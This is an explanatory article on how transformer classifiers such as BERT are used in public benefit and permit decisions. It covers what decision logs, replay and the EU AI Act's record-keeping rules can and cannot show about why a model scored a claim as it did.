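# Interpretability and traceability of transformer classifiers in high-stakes administrative decisions

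## How a transformer classifier enters an administrative decision

A transformer classifier is a neural network that takes in a text or a record and gives a score to each of a fixed set of categories, such as complaint or application, urgent or routine, or entitled or not entitled. Public bodies use these classifiers, along with many older and simpler models, to sort, score or recommend decisions on claims, permits and appeals. An authority can make a decision traceable by recording the model's input, version and output. This record does not explain why the model produced that output, which is a question of interpretability, or provide the legal grounds that the authority usually owes a refused claimant.

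### What counts as an administrative decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, treats a decision as administrative when an authorised official makes it under statutory or prerogative powers and it affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing an application for a permit or benefit, judging whether a person may enter the country, and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues and checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field fall outside the definition.

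A decision is high-stakes when a mistake causes the person a serious loss that is hard to reverse. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that departments must complete before a system goes live, turns this into a score. The questions cover effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the percentage a system scores places it in one of four levels. "High impact" starts at 51% and "very high impact" at 76%. The score reflects more than the stakes, since questions about data can add 55 points, compared with 52 for questions about impact. Under the directive's 2023 text, a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

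### Four jobs for a classifier

Routing is the least consequential job a classifier can do before an administrative decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a tool that gives each incoming letter one of nine theme labels, such as "change of address", and staff forward the letter to the relevant benefit line, according to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes another tool, which flags online messages from claimants where quick contact might reduce a risk of harm. Flagging these messages by hand took staff more than 24 hours.

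A scoring system assigns a number to a case but does not determine what happens next. DWP risk-scores almost a million claims a year for advance payments of Universal Credit, a UK benefit. Computer Weekly reported that, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's account of internal documents, this model shows consistent and statistically significant bias. A recommending system proposes an outcome, approve or deny, to an official. The Swedish employment service's tool for assessing jobseekers is an example. A system that decides alone issues the outcome without an official. These examples illustrate the roles a system can have but are not evidence about transformers in particular.

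These roles overlap. A score with a cut-off is already a recommendation, and a recommendation that nobody has time to check is in effect a decision. The Government of Canada defines partial automation broadly. A system partly automates a decision even if it only shows an officer a score or a summary and the officer makes the final decision. Triage also counts if the system derived the criteria, but not if the criteria are plain statutory facts such as age or province of residence.

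### From a letter to a score

In a hypothetical case that uses existing classifier technology, a former warehouse worker writes to a benefits agency to claim incapacity benefit. Her letter describes a back operation, says that she cannot stand for more than ten minutes and mentions a few weeks of part-time work that she had to give up. The agency's transformer classifier has two categories, "conditions met" and "conditions not met". It gives the letter a score of 0.38 for "conditions met". This is below the agency's threshold of 0.5, so the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a caseworker who has no training in machine learning.

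*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation. A year later, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) turned it into a general text model that needs only one extra layer to become a classifier. The steps below describe a forward pass, which is one run from input to output, in the smaller of BERT's two versions.

The software first splits the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a classification token at the front, which stands for no word and is used only at the end. It then converts each token into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Each embedding is the sum of three learned lists: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to (a single letter has only one). At this point, the learned list for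 the token "stand" is the same whether the writer means standing up or a market stall.

Attention brings in the context. From each token's list of numbers, the layer computes three new ones by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up for all tokens, these form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ in the formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

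The product $QK^{T}$ compares every token's query with every token's key and gives a large number where the two match well. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps these numbers moderate; Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64 and so divided by 8. They suspected that without this step the numbers would grow so large that training would almost stall. Softmax then turns each token's row of comparisons into positive shares that add up to one:

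$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Finally, each token receives a new list of numbers, the average of all the values weighted by these shares. For example, if we ignore the rest of the letter and the scaled comparisons of "stand" with "cannot", "stand" and "minutes" are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new list for "stand" then comes mostly from the value of "cannot", so a negation elsewhere in the sentence can change what the network computes for a word.

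BERT's smaller version runs this attention step twelve times in parallel in each layer, with different learned matrices, and joins the results. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. The model stacks twelve of these layers, so by the last one every position holds a mixture of information from the whole letter.

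The classification head uses only the final 768 numbers at the special token. It multiplies them by one row of learned weights per category, so two categories require 1,536 weights in addition to the 110 million in the layers below. In the invented case, the raw scores are 0.00 for "conditions met" and 0.49 for "conditions not met", which softmax turns into 0.38 and 0.62. These two numbers add up to one and people call them probabilities, but the agency would have to check against properly decided cases whether 38 in 100 letters with this score really meet the conditions.

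Training sets all these weights in two rounds. Devlin and colleagues first trained the network on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia to predict the 15% of tokens hidden in each text, and also to predict whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then adjusts every weight using labelled examples of the task. A benefits agency would naturally use past decisions as labels. The network can therefore learn anything in the letters that correlated with past refusals, whether or not it appears in the statute.

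Officials, or a contractor acting for them, set the 0.5 threshold separately from the network's weights. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) uses the two common options in its experiments, a cut-off fixed in advance at 0.5 and one fitted on development data. Even a fitted threshold depends on someone choosing whether to fit it for fewer wrong refusals or fewer wrong awards. If the agency lowered its threshold to 0.35, the warehouse worker's claim would pass with the same model and the same score, so the threshold is a policy choice even when it is stored in a configuration file.

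An agency could also skip fine-tuning and describe its categories to a ready-made model in a prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this on 46 English test sets with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Without any training on the tasks, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the task's own labelled data. Shortfalls were most often caused by an annotation convention that can't be inferred from the label's name. Administrative categories are likely to involve many such conventions, because the meaning of a label like "conditions met" depends on the regulation and years of practice in applying it.

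Fine-tuned models also have practical advantages. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives a time of 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised decision models, and half a second to five seconds for language models that write their answer token by token. Version control matters more to a public body than speed. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, argues that an organisation can store a fine-tuned model, fix its version and reproduce an old prediction, while a model behind a provider's interface may change without any action by the user. This argument does not depend on his accuracy comparison, which is weak evidence about benefit claims because it used film reviews, news topics and encyclopaedia entries, and its language models are no longer current.

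### Four questions about one refusal

The warehouse worker's case separates four terms that are easy to run together.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, settings and people produced a given decision. For example, the record of a refusal might include the letter that was classified, the model version, the score of 0.38 against a threshold of 0.5, and which caseworker confirmed the refusal and when.

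Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from input to output. It is a property of the model, so it hardly changes from one claimant to the next. Nobody can read through 110 million weights the way they can read through a list of forty weighted criteria, however complete the agency's records are.

An explanation is a testable statement, produced by some method, about why the model gave an output. An example is "The sentence about part-time work pulled the score below 0.5." The agency can test this by deleting the sentence and running the model again. If the score does not rise, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

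Reasons are the legal and factual grounds that administrative law requires an authority to state for its decision. "The medical report does not show the limit on standing that the regulation requires" is a reason, and it does not refer to the model. An accurate explanation of the model's score can be a very poor reason for the decision. For example, the score may have fallen because of the claimant's part-time work, while the regulation disregards short failed attempts to return to work. The agency has then learned something important about its classifier but still has no ground for refusing the claim.

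Official texts mark some of these differences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires traceable data in one clause and a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made in another. *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the EU AI Act, quotes a definition of transparency that names the two separately, calling for "appropriate traceability and explainability". Usage is less consistent elsewhere. Mozilla Foundation's *Navigating Transparency in EU's AI Act* describes interpretability as a much contested concept and cites one source that ties it to understandable meaning and another that ties it to traceability from input to output. Under the second definition, the agency could call its classifier interpretable if it kept a good log, even though the log would not help the claimant understand the decision.

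### Ten thousand citizen appeals

Detailed accounts of text classifiers at work inside government offices are scarce. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system for Russian-language citizen appeals, which are letters to a public authority, not legal challenges to a decision. The law sorts these letters into complaints, applications and proposals. To route each letter, the classifier suggests its type, and an operator confirms or corrects the suggestion before the letter is sent on.

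The study used 10,000 real appeals, with 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for the final test. Three experts checked and corrected the labels that operators had assigned in their daily work. The operators' original labels matched the corrected labels 67% of the time, and all five classifiers matched them more often.

| Who or what assigned the type | Accuracy on the test appeals | Transformer? |
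|---|---|---|
| Individual operators | 67% | – |
| Word counts with a linear support vector machine | 72% | No |
| Word counts weighted by rarity (TF-IDF), same method | 75% | No |
| fastText, which also uses fragments of words | 76% | No |
| Word2Vec + LSTM, which processes words in sequence | 78% (deployed) | No |
| Multilingual BERT | 82% | Yes |

The agency's system runs the LSTM, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Beskorovainyi gives practical reasons for not using BERT, the more accurate model. The government data centre had no graphics processors for running models. Training, including the choice of settings, took 95 minutes for the LSTM and 240 for BERT, which mattered because the team wanted to retrain often on the operators' corrections. An operator checks every suggestion anyway, so the four-point difference in accuracy only affects how often the operator has to correct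 one. That difference is also uncertain, because the two models' confidence intervals meet at 80%.

The 67% may be too favourable to the operators, because the experts started from the operators' labels instead of labelling blind. There may also be bias in the system's favour, since Beskorovainyi led the development of the commercial product, and the data are not public. A later audit of live cases found more than 95% of the classifications correct, but the auditors could see the category the system had assigned, and the model had been retrained several times by then. Beskorovainyi warns against comparing that number with the 78%. Average handling time fell from 22.5 to 10.25 minutes per appeal, and nearly all of the remaining time was human checking. The paper gives no details of how the agency measured this.

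The LSTM misclassified 330 test appeals. In 158 of them it confused complaints with applications, two types whose legal definitions overlap. Of 100 errors checked by hand, 42 were letters containing two requests of different types, such as a report of a broken lift and a plea to repair it, so no single label was correct. An explanation of the model's output could show which words led it to choose one type, but it could not fix a set of categories that allows only one label per letter.

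### Where transformers sit among public-sector systems

Much of the field evidence concerns other kinds of model, so it matters how systems differ. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they allow officials and citizens to do. Hand-coded systems follow rules written by people, as in the software that several US states use to check eligibility for benefits. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can inspect those rules. One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which uses a logistic regression to rate the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Auditors can examine its weights. Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, learn logic that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. General-purpose systems are black boxes pre-trained on broad data for many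 uses, and agentic systems also take actions over time.

BERT-type models belong to the general-purpose group. They are opaque, and an outside company has usually pre-trained them, so the agency controls neither the original data nor the design. For the appeals system, the agency avoided dependence on outside pre-training by choosing the LSTM, whose word vectors the team had trained on the appeals themselves, but this model was no easier to understand than a transformer. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore think that scholars of public administration need not worry much about the difference between recurrent networks and transformers. That seems right for the question of whether an official can follow the model's logic. It applies less to explanation methods that use attention weights, since the deployed LSTM has none.

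Readability also involves trade-offs, and it comes in degrees. A hand-coded system with thousands of intersecting rules can be impossible for anyone to follow, and a regression with thousands of variables is not much easier. Practitioners have drawn the line between readable and opaque models in different places. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on public-sector machine learning in five countries. Staff at two tax agencies told him that they could build neural networks but often chose not to, because colleagues trusted a system more when they knew its logic. Instead, they often deployed a logistic regression or a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees). Rystrøm and colleagues, however, count random forests as black boxes. One of the tax analysts told Veale that transparency also matters because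 the agency sometimes has to explain a decision to the taxpayer or defend it before a tribunal.

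## What a decision log records and what it can prove

A tribunal hearing the warehouse worker's appeal would want to know what happened to her letter on the day the agency refused the claim. The agency can answer from its decision log, which stores the inputs, versions, outputs, times and human actions for each decision. The agency chose which fields to store long before she appealed, and that choice limits what it can prove, because most missing fields cannot be recovered afterwards.

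### One log entry, field by field

The table shows what an entry for this invented case could contain.

| Field | Entry | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Scan of the two-page letter | Wrong data, such as another claimant's letter or a missing page |
| Input as preprocessed | Extracted text and list of tokens | Misread words, or text that the software cut off |
| Model and tokenizer version | Both 3.2 | An old version still running after an update |
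| Threshold | 0.5, with the approver's name | A threshold that someone moved without approval |
| Score | 0.38 for "conditions met" | An outcome that does not follow from the score; drift, across many entries |
| Time | 12 May, 09:14 | A refusal issued before the medical report arrived |
| What the official saw | "Refuse" and the score; letter not opened | An official who never opened the file |
| What the official did | Caseworker 17 confirmed after six seconds | Routine confirmation without review |

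Recording both input fields is useful because several faults can occur between them. Text recognition can turn "cannot stand" into "can stand". BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so software that shortens long letters may drop the page about the back operation. The tokenizer version matters because the tokenizer gives each word piece a number, which the model uses to look up its embedding. If the tokenizer belongs to another model, the numbers lead to the wrong embeddings, but the software may still return a normal-looking score.

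Drift is a gradual change in incoming cases that can make a model trained on older cases less accurate. It does not show up in a single log entry. If the share of letters scoring below 0.5 rises from 40% to 55% in six months with the same software and threshold, the letters have changed, because the model is fixed. The log alone cannot show whether the scores have also become less accurate.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that organisations often cannot establish which version of a model was live or who approved it. The evidence is spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a single chronological record that links technical changes to approvals and waivers. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, treats a log as faulty if it is not linked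 to the system version, is kept by hand or covers only a sample of cases.

The record should also be tamper-evident, as Ojewale and colleagues propose, because the agency is a party to the dispute. A common technique is to store each entry with a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits an entry's threshold, the hashes no longer match.

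Even an organisation that tries to comply can fail to record the item in the last row of the table. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging with the EU AI Act in mind. Its developers could inspect inputs and outputs, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked a result. To fix this, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, which might have reduced privacy.

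### Running the model again

Replay means running the stored model again on a stored input. An auditor checking the warehouse worker's score would:

1. retrieve the stored letter and check its hash against the log;
2. preprocess it with the logged software and tokenizer, and compare the tokens with the stored ones;
3. load the logged model version and run one forward pass;
4. compare the new score with 0.38 and apply the logged threshold.

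If an auditor replays a logged letter and gets the logged score, the auditor knows that this model produces this score from this letter. If the tokens differ from those in the log, the difference points to a preprocessing fault. If the tokens match but the scores don't, the cause is in the model or the computing environment. The auditor can also test an explanation of the score by replaying an altered letter, for instance with the sentence about part-time work removed. Neither test is possible if the agency overwrites the old model.

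The replayed score might be 0.3800002 instead of 0.38 even if nothing is wrong. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds this to 1.01.

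A transformer adds up hundreds of products for each number it computes, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. Servers often group requests that arrive close together into a batch and process them at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and the software may split the sums differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a request different results depending on which batch it joins. Fixing the random seed does not help, because a seed only controls random choices and a classifier normally makes none when it scores a letter.

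*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested cuBLAS, a standard library for multiplying matrices on GPUs, at twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64. On all three types of GPU tested, eleven of the batch sizes gave a result that was not bit-for-bit identical to the result for the same input as a single request.

Most of these differences are tiny, but they can grow when a model writes text. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites an experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token. A text generator feeds each token it chooses back into the model, so one small difference can change everything after it, whereas a classifier reads the letter once without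 this feedback. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers, found that batch size had little effect on those numbers while the model was reading its prompt.

Rounding is very unlikely to explain a score of 0.38 when the threshold is 0.5. It could change the outcome of a claim that scores 0.4999, especially if the model uses a 16-bit number format. One common format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that using 32-bit numbers largely removes errors from limited precision.

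To replay a decision exactly, the agency must keep the model, software versions, number format and type of GPU fixed. It also needs batch-invariant kernels, which are calculation routines that give the same result for a letter whatever else is in the batch. *DiFR* (2025) notes that under these conditions a verifier can run the model once and check that the results are exactly equal. The main drawback is lower speed. In the cuBLAS study, routines re-tuned for each batch size were 5 to 25% faster than batch-invariant ones on two of the GPUs for batches of up to 16, and 2 to 9% faster for batches of 32. An agency with a small classifier could instead score each letter on its own, both originally and in the replay.

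An agency that cannot reproduce scores exactly should replay unchanged letters under different server loads to measure how much the scores vary. Mahale's rule is to report no effect smaller than this variation. If the scores vary by 0.001 and deleting a sentence changes the score by 0.0005, the test has not shown that the sentence affected the score.

### What Article 12 requires

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including benefit classifiers, to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

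All three purposes concern the system as a whole. Mahale checked the articles they refer to and found no requirement to record which component caused a particular output. The Act's documentation and record-keeping rules for high-risk systems use the word "traceability" only once, in the sentence that introduces the three purposes, and the Act does not define it. The level of traceability only has to suit the system's intended purpose. A log could arguably comply by supporting monitoring of the whole system, even if it lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the warehouse worker's refusal.

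Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a benefits classifier. *ComplianceAtlas* describes a system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags as mandatory fields, and they are sensible ones, but Article 12 does not list them.

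Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so, as Mahale points out, the description of a system can be kept twenty times as long as the record of its decisions. If the warehouse worker's hearing took place nine months after the refusal, an agency that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted her entry. The agency could keep logs longer to cover appeals, but storing letters about people's health for years raises data protection questions. Authorities will be able to demand the logs from providers, but providers mostly decide how detailed the logs are.

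### A circular reference and a draft standard

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal duties that standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging as one of ten areas for which it has requested such standards. However, the request doesn't specify what logs must contain. As Mahale shows, it requires the standards bodies to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12", which also leaves the contents open.

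The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have since drafted a logging standard, prEN 18229-1. Mahale treated its requirements as unknown because drafts at this stage are not public, but a preview outlines the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate clauses on events to log for each of the three purposes, on storage and retention, and on biometric systems. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a table of "traceability levels". The finished standard may therefore specify details missing from the Act.

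The draft may still leave the choice of fields to providers. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the engineering association VDE, an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 called for logging during normal operation, during automated monitoring and when people intervene. It prescribed no fixed schema but offered a sample data structure that providers could adapt.

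Neither standard was final in June, when Smith reviewed them in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The public enquiry on prEN 18229-1 ran until 20 August 2026. In October the Commission announced the first citation of a harmonised standard under the Act, but it covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). In November the EU's ombudswoman called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports.

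### Who had authority and who looked at the case

Most current logs cover system events such as inputs, outputs, versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out, and system events don't show these. The paper proposes recording when authority passes between parties, the system's declared and actual roles, the points at which people checked its work, how they corrected problems, what the outputs were based on, and who was responsible for the final decision.

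In the benefits case, the system's declared role might be to advise the caseworker. If caseworkers confirm 99.8% of its proposed refusals within ten seconds, its actual role is closer to deciding. The log might also record that caseworker 17 needed a manager's permission to overturn a proposed refusal but not to confirm one, which a reader could not learn from an entry containing only "confirmed".

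The paper illustrates its schema with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. These examples clarify the problem but do not show how common it is. The paper's reading of Article 12 is also disputable, because that article mentions the people who verify results only in the list for biometric systems. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14, on human oversight, is a stronger basis for demanding richer records. A bare log can satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. This reading fits the wording better, but the agency would need much the same records under either reading, since it would struggle to prove effective oversight without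 them.

Even detailed interaction records cannot prove that a caseworker read the letter. They can show that he never opened it, or that he had it open for four minutes.

### Four levels of record

Mahale sets out four levels of record-keeping, from what providers must file under the Act to a record that supports claims about causes. He designed them for agents, which make a series of model calls, searches and tool uses before reaching a decision. The table adapts them to a single classifier.

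| Level | What the record makes possible | What the agency and provider need |
|---|---|---|
| L0: filed under the Act | Monitoring the system as a whole | Technical documentation and the events the provider chose to log |
| L1: reconstructable | Putting the steps of one decision in order | A case number linking the letter, tokens, score, threshold and caseworker's action |
| L2: replayable | Testing what a different input would have produced | The model's weights, details of software and hardware, and any outside data as it stood that day |
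| L3: attributable and contestable | Checking a claim about causes against the other side's objections | Logs kept as long as the documentation, a known holder for each part, and test results that include failed tests |

Mahale considers the step from L1 to L2 the most important, though no provision of the Act requires it. The step is much easier for a classifier than for an agent. An agent's record must preserve the source of every random choice and, at considerable expense, the probabilities from which the model drew each token. A classifier that makes no random choices needs neither. The smaller version of BERT takes up only about 440 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers, so an agency could keep every version it has used.

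L3 depends more on contracts and retention rules than on storage. If a vendor runs the model while the agency records what caseworkers do, neither holds the whole record, and the vendor may delete an old version of the model before an appeal is over. No provider has yet tried to meet Mahale's specification. He cautions that a complete record makes it possible to investigate causes but does not guarantee an accurate answer.

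### Traceability as a fallback

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI accepted in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, it wrote, other measures may be necessary, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) similarly argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that auditability makes formal oversight and remedies possible where explainability is lacking. But they also think explainability makes audits more effective, so they do not regard auditability as a full substitute for it.

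The fallback works best for procedural faults. If the agency had scored the wrong letter or used a threshold nobody had approved, the log could give it grounds to reopen the claim without anyone having to understand the network. It is much less useful if the classifier gave too much weight to a few weeks of part-time work. The auditor would find the right letter, an approved model version and a score of 0.38 that came out the same on every replay.

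## Why the log does not contain the model's decision logic

An auditor who has confirmed the score of 0.38 still can't say what in the warehouse worker's letter produced it. Many different decision rules would have produced the logged outputs from the logged inputs. The stored model specifies which of these rules the agency applied, but it does so in 110 million numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

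### Two classifiers with the same log

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, see only three yes-or-no cues in each claim: whether there is a doctor's note, whether the letter is longer than a page, and whether it mentions part-time work. A awards the benefit whenever there is a doctor's note, and B awards it whenever the letter is longer than a page. In this invented example, the agency has logged the first four claims.

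| Claim | Doctor's note | Long letter | Part-time work | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | award | award |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | award | award |
| 3 | no | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| 5 (not logged) | yes | no | no | award | refuse |

Suppose classifier A grants a benefit when the claimant sends a doctor's note, and classifier B grants it when the claimant's letter is long. In the four logged claims, the claimants who sent a doctor's note were also the ones who wrote long letters, so A and B make the same decisions and a reader can't tell from these records which one the agency runs. On a fifth claim, with a doctor's note and a short letter, A would grant the benefit and B would refuse it.

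A and B are two of the 16 rules that fit the log perfectly. Three cues allow 2³ = 8 different claims, and a rule must give an outcome for each. The log gives the outcome for four of these claims. The other four could each be awarded or denied, so 2⁴ = 16 rules are possible. If the agency then logs an award on claim 5, this eliminates B and leaves eight rules. One of them awards the benefit to claims with a doctor's note unless the letter is short and mentions part-time work.

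In general, with $k$ yes-or-no cues and $n$ distinct logged cases, the number of rules that fit the log is

$$2^{\,2^k-n}$$

With ten yes-or-no cues, a log of 500 distinct cases fits $2^{1024-500}=2^{524}$ different decision rules, a number with 158 digits. Each new distinct case halves that number, but only a log of all 1,024 possible cases would leave a single rule. For letters, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and room for about 500 of them, BERT could receive more than $10^{2000}$ different inputs.

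Logging scores as well as outcomes doesn't solve the problem. A reader who sees that one letter scored 0.38 can't infer the score of any other letter without already knowing something about the form of the model.

### What the count ignores

The figure of $2^{524}$ exaggerates the practical difficulty, because most of these rules are arbitrary lists of outcomes that no training method would plausibly produce. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain that learning from a limited sample always requires a built-in preference for some rules over others, such as simple ones. Restricting the choice to rules that add up weighted cues and compare the total with a cut-off, for example, leaves fewer than $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible rules on ten cues. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) therefore measures the ambiguity as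 a share of the space of models rather than as a raw count of rules.

Experiments show that ordinary training can still leave important differences between models. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classification head and the order of the training examples.

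On ordinary test sentences, the models were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped, where a model has to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better models as using syntax and the others as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

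All 100 models gave the correct label on 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples, so a log of those cases would contain the same labels whichever model produced them. The scores would probably differ slightly, but a reader couldn't tell from them which model took account of word order. This matters to a benefits agency because "the doctor overruled the assessor" and "the assessor overruled the doctor" differ only in word order.

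*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that perform equally well on held-out data, even with the same training data and type of model. The problem also affects public decisions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that equally accurate models are common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending, and that listing them all is generally intractable.

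Models can rely on different evidence even when they make the same prediction. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 small networks and compared pairs that gave the same prediction. They used attribution methods, which score each input feature's share in the output, to measure how much the top-ranked features overlapped. On tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest between networks with different random starting weights. This is weaker evidence than McCoy and colleagues' results, because the networks were not transformers and, as Apicella and colleagues caution, different attributions do not prove that the underlying mechanisms differ.

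An important cue may also be too rare to stand out in a log. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) paired certain actors' names with positive or negative film reviews in a classifier's training data. When 1% of the data contained such a name, the classifier relied on it almost completely and misclassified every test review in which the name appeared with the opposite sentiment. A classifier for benefit claims could rely on a clinic's letterhead in the same way. If 1% of claims included a letter from that clinic, a log of 500 claims would contain about five of them, and if all five claims were weak, the refusals would look correct.

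Retraining can change the model's decision rule without visibly changing the overall results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a benefits model that relied heavily on work history and, after retraining, relies on medical evidence instead. The log would show a new version number and perhaps the same refusal rate, but claimants would need to send different evidence.

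### What the stored weights settle

If the agency has archived the weights of the logged version, they determine a single rule that gives a score for every possible letter, including letters nobody has sent. The agency can therefore compute the score for any letter, but it still has no description of what the scores depend on.

The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights. About 23 million are token embeddings and 85 million are in the twelve layers, roughly 7 million in each. No single weight represents a doctor's note or part-time work. Neural networks usually represent concepts like these as patterns across many numbers, which researchers call distributed representations, and each number is part of many patterns.

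Suppose a layer had only two units, or positions in its list of numbers, and training led it to represent difficulty standing as (1, 0), paid work as (0, 1) and a doctor's note as (0.7, 0.7). The second unit responds to both paid work and doctor's notes, so a reader who sees 0.7 there can't tell a doctor's note from a weak sign of paid work. Checking the first unit sometimes helps, but a letter about both difficulty standing and paid work gives (1, 1), which points in the same direction as a doctor's note. BERT has 768 numbers for each token in each layer, and training doesn't produce a record of what the patterns in them represent.

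Tokens also change each other's effect. In the warehouse worker's letter, "part-time work" might lower the score by itself but raise it when combined with "had to give up", since a failed attempt to work supports her claim. The weights contain no fixed contribution for the phrase because attention depends on the whole letter. Each later layer also combines numbers that already contain information from several tokens.

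The agency could save every activation, meaning every intermediate number the network computes. For a letter of 400 tokens, this would include about 23 million attention weights, 15 million numbers inside the feed-forward networks and 4 million in the layers' outputs. At 32 bits each, these numbers would take up about 166 megabytes, more than a third of the size of the model.

An agency that can exactly rerun the model on the letter would learn nothing new from this file, because the letter and the weights already determine every number in it. The file would mainly be useful if the agency had lost the model. It would also be as hard to read as the weights. Caputo writes that in the most advanced models, the reasons for a decision exist, "if anywhere", in activation patterns that humans cannot presently interpret. BERT is far smaller, but its activations are also unlabeled. Attention weights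 link identifiable tokens, but researchers dispute whether they explain the output. Researchers using circuit analysis to try to trace a network's internal mechanisms start from these numbers and still have to work out what they mean.

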